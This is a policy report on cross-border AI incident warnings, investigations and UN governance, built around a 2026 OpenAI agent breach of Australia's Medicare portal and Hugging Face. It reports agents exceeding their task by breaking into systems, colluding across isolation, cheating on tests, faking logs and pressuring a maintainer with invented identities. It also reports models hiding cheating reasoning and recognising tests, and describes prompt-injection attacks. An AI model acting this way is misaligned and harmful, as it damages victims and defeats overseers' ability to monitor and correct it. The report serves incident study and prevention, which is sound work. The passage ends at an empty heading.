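In November the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

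| Australian date, 2026 | Event | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old agent runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | OpenAI |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email | The agency's cybersecurity team |
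| 14–15 September | The team investigates and confirms the flaw | The agency's technology executives |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and national cybersecurity officials |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The time difference probably explains this date, since it was still 18 June in California.

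News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI did not record the breach for the first 54 days, then took another 29 to write to Australia. The Australian government took nine more days to pass the message to the prime minister's office.

OpenAI could have sent a useful warning before it knew about Medicare. On 21 July it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It could have told governments that day that there might be other victims and described what to look for in their logs. By 12 August it knew which agency to contact. On 10 September it wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Telephoning the agency's security centre, which operates around the clock, would probably have saved a day and a half.

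The email's wording was also unhelpful, because it reported a "security vulnerability" before explaining that a model had already used the flaw to read internal files. Staff treated it as a possible flaw that they needed to confirm, which is reasonable for a tip-off from a stranger. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). He described the Medicare breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, the agent may also have compromised three other government systems, whose operators needed an early warning just as much.

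### The line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the most powerful models and little trust in each other, are the only two governments that have publicly agreed to set up a direct line for AI incidents. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two countries would hold talks on AI. It gave no date, and the United States made no similar announcement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By July the two sides were planning to talk in September, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

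On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the proposal, and China did not immediately say whether it would accept. China accepted within days, and on 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue.

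The US and Chinese texts are short and differ slightly. The table draws on three articles. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) summarises the White House fact sheet, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compares the two.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
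| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| What the channel covers | AI incidents; Bessent later specified serious ones involving a country's own SI models | AI-related incidents |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits of advanced AI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | By November | In November |

The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". If the American term covers only the most advanced models, a dangerous fault in an ordinary medical chatbot might fall under the Chinese description of the channel but not the American one.

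Bessent's phrase leaves a bigger gap because it covers only a country's own models. Suppose the agents had attacked a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face. Like Hugging Face, the company would not have known whose agents they were, so China would have had no incident involving a Chinese model to report. The United States would have had nothing to report until OpenAI recognised the agents. Countries should therefore also be able to use the channel to ask questions, such as whether anyone recognises a pattern of activity.

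EconoTimes found no public answer to who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what a government should do after an alert. Neither government has published a time limit for replies. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry counts the September meeting as the first AI dialogue and says it took place within the countries' trade consultations. Trade officials can negotiate the channel, but they are not the obvious people to receive an urgent alert about an intrusion. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit also produced a plan for a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. Nobody has said which channel would be used to report a military AI failure.

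On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the countries exchange methods for testing models before release.

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the incident channel or a round of the dialogue. Trump told NBC that both leaders saw value in "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Public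 accounts don't establish whether officials held the promised round, and neither government has announced how the channel will work. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

Even a well-staffed channel would depend on what companies tell their governments. In an interview for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the channel is within easy reach but doubts that the two countries will use it effectively. Lim and Kok add that the plan leaves out the private sector. The US federal scheme for reporting control incidents is voluntary, so an American company could know for a month that its agent had broken into a Chinese ministry without telling the US government,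 which then couldn't warn China.

### Singapore's proposal for a wider exchange

A direct line between two governments wouldn't have helped Australia. At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot that any interested country could join.

The proposal differs from the US-China channel in what it would collect. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) explains that reports would come from governments, businesses and others that use AI, because most safety information comes from the developers of frontier models. The reports would cover serious failures and near misses, including events that no law requires anyone to report. For example, a hospital in one country could report that a dosing tool made a dangerous recommendation, and hospitals in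 other participating countries could check whether they use the same tool.

Participants would first agree on incident categories and which details to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and test the process before deciding whether to extend it. Wong wants the exchange to respect security and commercial secrets.

Finland and Norway responded in a joint statement that interested countries would hold expert-level talks on making AI safer and more secure. They set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

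Starting small makes sense because a handful of countries can find problems with their reporting forms within a few months. But a pilot that collects reports and looks for patterns may be too slow for an intrusion that is still under way. Urgent warnings would need a separate route, even if both routes used the same categories. Wong's proposal also places no duty on the American and Chinese companies that hold the logs.

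China prefers an even wider forum. In reply to a question in September, its foreign ministry said it was willing to continue talks with Washington but that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### What existing groups share

Governments already have two groups that might seem suited to passing warnings between countries. One is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects the government bodies that test advanced models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

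The network's members compare ways of testing models and run joint tests. In 2025, several of them tested AI agents in different languages for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks. This work helps countries understand each other's test results, but the network has no public procedure for warning members about an incident. Although Australia is a member, its AI Safety Institute waited nine days for news of the Medicare breach.

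The other group is the G7, whose Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework in which companies answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. Some of the questions concern how a company manages incidents and shares information about them. The answers can show that a company has a plan for telling outsiders about an intrusion, but they don't alert readers when one has just happened.

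Neither arrangement carries incident warnings, though both could support a system that does. The network's members employ people who already know each other and can understand a technical alert. The G7 questionnaire could ask each developer to name an emergency contact for foreign governments. But China belongs to neither group, and a testing institute usually lacks the power to disconnect a hospital's server.

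### What a working procedure needs

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the US-China channel needs designated contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. The Medicare breach suggests a fuller list:

1. **Contact points.** Each country names one office that answers day and night, plus a backup. The office needs an up-to-date list of the people who can act, including those at hospitals, power companies and AI developers.
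2. **A common form.** The first message gives the model if the sender knows it, what it did and when, whether it is still active, and which traces to look for. It also states plainly whether an intrusion has already happened. The sender can leave gaps and fill them later.
3. **Levels of confidentiality.** Cybersecurity teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol. Red limits a message to named recipients, amber to their organisation and clients who need to know, and green to the professional community, while clear allows publication.
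4. **A deadline.** The clock starts when the sender has good reason to think another country is affected, as with nuclear and health notifications, and does not wait for the investigation to end.
5. **Acknowledgement.** A named person confirms having read the message. If no confirmation arrives within, say, two hours, the sender tries the backup. Confirming receipt doesn't mean accepting that the warning is true.
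6. **Drills.** Governments send test warnings at awkward times and measure how long they take to reach someone who can disconnect a system.

Regular testing of a warning channel is easy to neglect. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and its operators sent test messages every hour. An AI channel might go unused for a year, long enough for a contact to change jobs or a password to expire.

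If such a procedure had required OpenAI to send a first warning within 24 hours of recording the Medicare breach, and the Australian government had allowed itself another 24 hours to inform the prime minister's office, the office would have received the news by 14 August, 36 days earlier than it did. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

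If the company must send its warning through its own government, officials can add intelligence and vouch for the message, but they can also delay it for diplomatic reasons. Writing directly to the affected country is faster, but the company may pick the wrong address, as OpenAI did. It would be safer to require the company to send the same form to both governments' contact points at once.

### Secrets and weaknesses

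Governments have reason to worry about what a warning reveals. A country that is told an American AI agent has found a way into a type of industrial software learns that the software has a flaw, and American factories may use it too. The country also learns something about what an unreleased model can do.

A first warning can leave out most of this, much as a nuclear notification leaves out the reactor's design. The recipient mainly needs to know which systems to check and what traces an intruder leaves. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, similarly suggests that the United States and China begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Warnings are harder to send when the traces reveal how the attack works. The sender can reasonably wait for a repair if the software's maker can fix the flaw in a day and nothing is under attack. But if agents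 are already inside a foreign power grid, waiting to protect the secret could leave people without electricity.

### False warnings

A warning may also be wrong, or a government may send it to damage a competitor. The US-China channel is starting at a time of suspicion. In early September three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying the output of American models in "malicious campaigns", and China called the accusation groundless. If the US then warned other countries that one of those companies' models was dangerous, China might see the warning as an attempt to take away the company's customers.

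The recipient doesn't have to trust the sender, though. It has to decide which response the warning justifies. Suppose a rival reports that AI agents are inside a power company's control system. If that is true and nobody acts, the damage will be $200 million. Searching the logs costs $100,000 and would find the agents in time, after which the company would have to spend $20 million on disconnecting the system. A search therefore saves $180 million if the warning is true, and it is worth making when

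probability that the warning is true × $180 million > $100,000,

which means a probability above about one in 1,800. If there is no time to search, disconnecting the system straight away is worthwhile only when the probability is above $20 million / $200 million, or 10 per cent. A government can thus afford to check warnings from a rival that it hardly believes, while demanding better evidence before it shuts anything down. A rival could abuse this by sending a thousand false warnings, which would cost $100 million to check. That would be hard to hide if both sides kept a record of every warning and its outcome.

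Intent is harder to establish. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A country could prevent this by promptly reporting that its agents have escaped and that nobody ordered them to attack. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so the recipient would need evidence that is hard to fake, such as access to some of the agents' logs or proof that the sender is shutting them down.

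### When nobody answers

Communication between the United States and China has failed before. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. The Chinese ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

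AI warnings should be somewhat less vulnerable to this. The defense secretary wanted a conversation, and taking such a call is a political gesture for a minister. An AI warning can be a written message between duty officers, which delivers its information even if nobody replies. Governments could also agree in advance that acknowledging a warning has no diplomatic meaning, so that a junior official can do it during a quarrel.

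A country that sends a warning often also needs a reply. If American officials are trying to find every server that an escaped agent has reached and China doesn't reply, they can't tell whether China has found nothing, is still looking, or has found the agent and is studying it. The sender could try another route, such as a third country or the two countries' cybersecurity emergency teams, which have their own contacts. It could also publish the warning. That would reach the servers' owners without China's help, but it would also alert anyone hoping to exploit the same flaw.

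## Investigating incidents and spreading the lessons

A government can send a warning before anyone knows why an AI system failed. Finding the cause takes longer, and several parties often hold parts of the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* groups the possible causes into three kinds. In the invented case of the hospital tool that recommended ten times the safe dose of a drug, the fault may be in the system itself, such as bad training data. It may be in the context, for instance if the hospital's drug list gave the wrong concentration. Or the tool may have had the right information and used it wrongly, which the paper calls a cognitive error. An investigator has to tell these causes apart, because a new drug list won't help if the training data was at fault.

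### The evidence and why it goes missing

The most useful evidence is the activity log, which contains all the model's inputs and outputs, each action the agent took, and the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. In the hospital case, the log would show which concentration the tool had read. Written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer, so investigators have to compare it with the agent's actions.

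Logs take up space and contain private information, so companies delete them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed with some customers to store nothing by default. If a 30-day limit had applied to the log of the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the log would have been deleted 24 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

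Discrimination can take even longer to notice. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet, will require companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months. If a hiring tool rejects women unfairly for a year before anyone complains, the employer could lawfully have deleted the logs from the first six months.

To run the case again, an investigator also needs to know the model's exact version and settings, and preferably to have access to the model. Developers update their models often, and a hospital may not know which version it was using. Even the developer may struggle to explain a fault. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem.

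Records of the agent's instructions and permissions are usually in several places, because the developer writes some instructions, the business that deploys the agent writes others, and the user adds a request and perhaps a password. Outsiders may learn little about what went wrong. In EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but it isn't clear from the public notices whether Copilot failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

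Finally, investigators need records of the company's decisions. Sidhu and colleagues include approvals, documented safeguards, lists of assumed risks and changes made after release. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that an automated alert led an OpenAI team to evidence of the agents' activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An investigator would want to know whom that team told, but there may be no written record of the conversation, or the company's lawyers may advise it to withhold the relevant document.

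GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data frontier developers must preserve. It also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which Hugging Face lacked in July. Developers could make their agents attach a digital signature to every request, but an agent using stolen credentials may not attach one. Developers would therefore also have to search their own logs when a victim sends them traces of an attack.

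### What the inquiries into the Hugging Face breach found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to its offices for a total of six days. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, 45 days after the attack ended. They found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had begun looking for ways to cheat because the test's designers had unknowingly included impossible tasks.

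OpenAI had said in July that the agents carried out the attack to get the test answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, but all the fakes the researchers found were small and easy to spot.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agents' activity had begun in May, and by 19 July they had also compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The inquiry also excluded the company's investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the researchers could say whether they thought a cut was important. One cut they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. The largest open question is still why that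 model behaved as it did.

There was too much evidence for the researchers to read in full. Each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to finish all 1,300 or so in six days, and many transcripts were millions of words long. The researchers relied instead on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied.

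To estimate how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board, with a margin of error of about six percentage points because of the sample size. OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

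Other inquiries are looking for wrongdoing. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list those by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour rather than on how managers set up the tests may end up helping the company defend itself. OpenAI's own account has shifted towards the models' behaviour. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first saw the breach mainly as a security issue and later as a result of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

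### The UN panel's brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that this could happen when an AI system has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. According to the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, all three conditions occurred together that summer in a real system outside the laboratory.

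The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were improving more slowly than models' capabilities. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better security around the test environment may not be enough, because a more capable agent could understand the security measures and plan around them. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It made no recommendations, but described methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt.

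Tucker and colleagues question why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it framed the problem as one of AI agents. They also charge that the panel treats a corporate failure as a technical one, which is only partly fair, since the panel did name the neglect of basic security. But the panel based its account on the two companies' disclosures, METR's report and wider research, so it could not fill the gaps that OpenAI's limits had left, including what managers knew in May and June.

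### Running an incident again

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in late July. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that AI agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and had invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters against cyber misuse. It reviewed 122 runs across seven models (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*).

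Anthropic planned to assess the transcripts from the institute's testing of its model Claude Mythos 5. Transcripts show what a model did and the reasoning it wrote out, but rerunning the scenario and changing one condition at a time can also show which conditions affected the model's behavior. METR could not do this with OpenAI's unreleased model.

In a case like the institute's, an investigator could compare runs that use the original instructions with runs that add a sentence saying the maintainer is a real person outside the test. If the model attacked less often with the added sentence, it may originally have taken the maintainer for part of an exercise. That explanation would be less likely if the model attacked just as often.

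A lower attack rate could also mislead the investigator. Every replay is a test, and the model may behave better because it has recognised that it is being tested.

Replays need many runs. Suppose a model attacks in 20 per cent of runs, and a clearer instruction would cut that to 10 per cent. An investigator using the usual test for statistical significance would miss the difference about seven times in ten with 50 runs of each version, and about two times in ten with 200 runs of each.

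### Who should investigate?

| | The company | A national board | An international team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low, since it judges its own staff and product | Higher, unless the government wants to protect its AI industry | Highest, if no one government picks the members |
| Access | Complete and immediate | Good, if the law lets it demand records | Depends on the host country |
| Speed | Days for the first facts | Weeks or months | Slowest, unless governments choose the team in advance |
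| Secrecy | Can hide faults as well as secrets | National law can protect secrets | More governments could learn them |

A company can search its records on a scale that outsiders can't match. After four earlier incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during tests, Anthropic used software to pick out 9.2 million suspicious transcripts and had Claude review them. The review found no other case as severe. The result is useful, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for it, and a Claude model was checking the conduct of Claude models.

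Inviting outside investigators helps, but it doesn't make them fully independent. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted computing credits worth about $400,000 for the work. It also admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The access investigators are given can also shape what they believe. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts and added a set of 1,196 only for the last visit. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, said that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" at that point.

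A national board with legal powers could investigate without an invitation. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends a compulsory national system, and puts frontier AI in the same "security-critical" group as nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. But the proposal covers incidents that occur after a model's release, so it could miss a breach like the one at Hugging Face, where an unreleased model did most of the damage. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, which EU law does not currently do.

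Such a board would need much more access than METR had in August. METR published its own proposal for investigations on 28 July, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts sooner.

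An international team is most useful when the evidence is spread over several countries, or when the victims don't trust the developer's government. But under international law, officials need a state's consent to use their powers on its territory. If an AI agent from San Francisco broke into an Australian website, Australian investigators would have no right to enter an office there without US consent. The United States could agree case by case, or it could join a treaty that gives consent in advance. A treaty binds governments, so Congress would probably also have to pass a law that obliges companies to cooperate, as it did in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. International inspectors can visit private chemical plants in the United States, and if an owner refuses, the government seeks a warrant.

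The EU can also use the size of its market to demand documents and access to models from any developer that sells there, but this doesn't entitle its officials to search an American office. Smaller countries have less to bargain with.

A national board in the developer's country could lead the investigation with help from experts from the affected countries, much as happens with air crashes under Annex 13. The foreign experts could examine logs and question staff on the company's premises, but not take copies home. This would protect most secrets while letting the victims' governments see whether the board had ignored anything. The arrangement would work poorly if the host government had itself ordered the attack or wanted to shield the company, because the affected countries would then have only the evidence on their own servers.

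### Passing on the lessons

GovAI wants developers to write plans to fix the failures that investigations find, and wants someone to check that they carry the plans out. This is hard to check if a plan only promises to "improve monitoring". It is easier if the plan promises that any sign of internet access from a closed test will reach the security team within an hour, because an outsider can set off a false alarm and time the response.

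A fix may also remove the symptom without removing the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites research finding that strongly penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the cheating. An inspector who saw only that the suspicious reasoning had disappeared would wrongly conclude that the fix had worked. The follow-up therefore has to test how the model behaves in situations the developer didn't train it on.

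Other developers need the lesson too. The agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum is probably the quickest way to share it, since a company can warn its competitors without publishing anything. According to the Future of Life Institute, though, the agreement covers only national security and public safety, such as chemical and biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It would give a company that found out why its hiring tool rejected women no reason to tell anyone. GovAI would require lessons to reach the whole industry, but EU law doesn't require developers to share them routinely.

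Publication reaches everyone else, including victims, smaller developers and foreign regulators. Insurers can also use information about incidents to estimate risks, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes.

Attackers can read the same reports. An account of how an agent got into a server could help someone repeat the attack, particularly where the owners of similar servers haven't installed the repair. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker privately and wait, often for 90 days, before they publish. AI investigators could do the same. Much of what other developers need to learn wouldn't help anyone break in, such as the fact that agents communicated through a shared internal tool or that two teams failed to share their findings.

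Publishing reports on AI incidents also carries a less familiar risk, because developers train models on text from the internet. A detailed report on how investigators caught agents faking their logs could end up in the training data of a later model, which might then fake its own logs better. Investigators could leave their detection methods out of the public version and share them confidentially with other developers and regulators.

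Someone also has to decide what to leave out of a public report. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property rather than to keep the excerpts from attackers. A company that controls the cuts can remove embarrassing or commercially valuable material along with dangerous material, so a national board should decide what to cut after hearing the company's objections.

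## What the UN's scientific panel and yearly dialogue can do

The UN's scientific panel has the job of summarising research. When it wrote about the Hugging Face breach, it could not question OpenAI's staff or demand the company's logs. Neither the panel nor the yearly Global Dialogue collects incident reports, although an early plan for the Dialogue included sharing incidents.

### From an advisory report to two new bodies

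In October 2023 the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, selected from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), shows which countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had joined none.

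The Advisory Body made seven proposals: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building expertise, a global fund, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules. Its members thought that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also wanted proposals the UN could realistically carry out within a year. But they left the question open, writing that AI might come to need "more resources and more authority", including for verification and emergency response.

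In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that committed governments to creating the panel and starting the dialogue. Governments then negotiated the details for 11 months, and the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is more modest than the Advisory Body's plan.

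| | Advisory Body's proposal | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| AI incidents | Governments voluntarily share significant ones that stretched or overwhelmed their agencies | Not mentioned |
| Panel's publications | Annual report, quarterly digests on development, special reports on new risks | Annual report, and briefs when the Panel thinks them necessary |
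| Support | A new AI office | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations |

Under the original plan, Australia could have told other governments about the Medicare breach during a regular agenda item, though it might have had to wait months for the next meeting. The resolution invites governments to share "lessons learned", so a delegation can still bring up an incident, but there is no procedure for doing so.

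### How governments chose the Panel and limited it

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel's 40 seats, according to a United Nations media advisory (2026). After an open call, the secretary-general recommended a list of people, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The General Assembly then appointed the members for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. China, Germany and the United States each have two members. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

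The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025 but requested a recorded vote on the appointments on 12 February 2026. Its delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). American opposition still matters because most of the companies whose information the Panel needs are based in the United States.

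The resolution restricts the Panel in three main ways:

- It may analyse only existing research, so it can't run its own tests or investigations.
- It must not tell governments what to do. Its reports should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".
- It must leave out military AI.

At the launch of the Panel's first report, a journalist asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. According to a UN transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work, and Ressa said that avoiding them made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. In practice, the Panel's statements can be hard to distinguish from recommendations. For example, it wrote that incident-reporting frameworks "need to account for attribution and operational control".

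The resolution gives the Panel no budget of its own. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund have contributed money or help, and 21 people supported the first report, nine of them rapporteurs from other parts of the UN. The UN is short of cash. At the same launch, Guterres complained that the UN's rules had long required it to return unspent funds that member states had never paid.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

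The Panel first met in March 2026 and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa said they wrote the report in about a month and a half, using figures through May. The report represents a broad consensus, which means no member has to endorse every point. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

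The report covers seven domains: AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance.

On safety, the Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. AI companies design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the data that those companies choose to share. "Human oversight" is not yet a measurable requirement.

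The security findings include both risks and benefits. Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. But AI helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The attack on Hugging Face began nine days after the report came out.

A few countries build most AI, according to the report. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The Panel argues that giving other countries access to these models won't close the gap, because a country that depends on foreign AI has little control over its standards and safeguards.

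AI systems can treat people unequally depending on their language. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages already have the data and other foundations needed for meaningful inclusion in AI systems, but developers don't serve them. It also found growing evidence that badly designed or poorly tested systems contribute to discrimination. Most research on AI's effects comes from wealthy, English-speaking settings, so the Panel's evidence has much the same bias as the incident databases.

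The report covers incident data only briefly. It mentions incident reporting as one way to follow how systems behave after release, along with usage data and users' own accounts. It describes the OECD and MIT as maintaining independent incident databases, but MIT's tracker relies on the AI Incident Database, which the Panel doesn't mention. The report gives no overall count of AI incidents and doesn't include unrecorded incidents in its list of seven gaps in the evidence. This is a missed opportunity, because the Panel's mandate allows it to explain to governments what incident counts can and can't show.

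### The first Dialogue in Geneva

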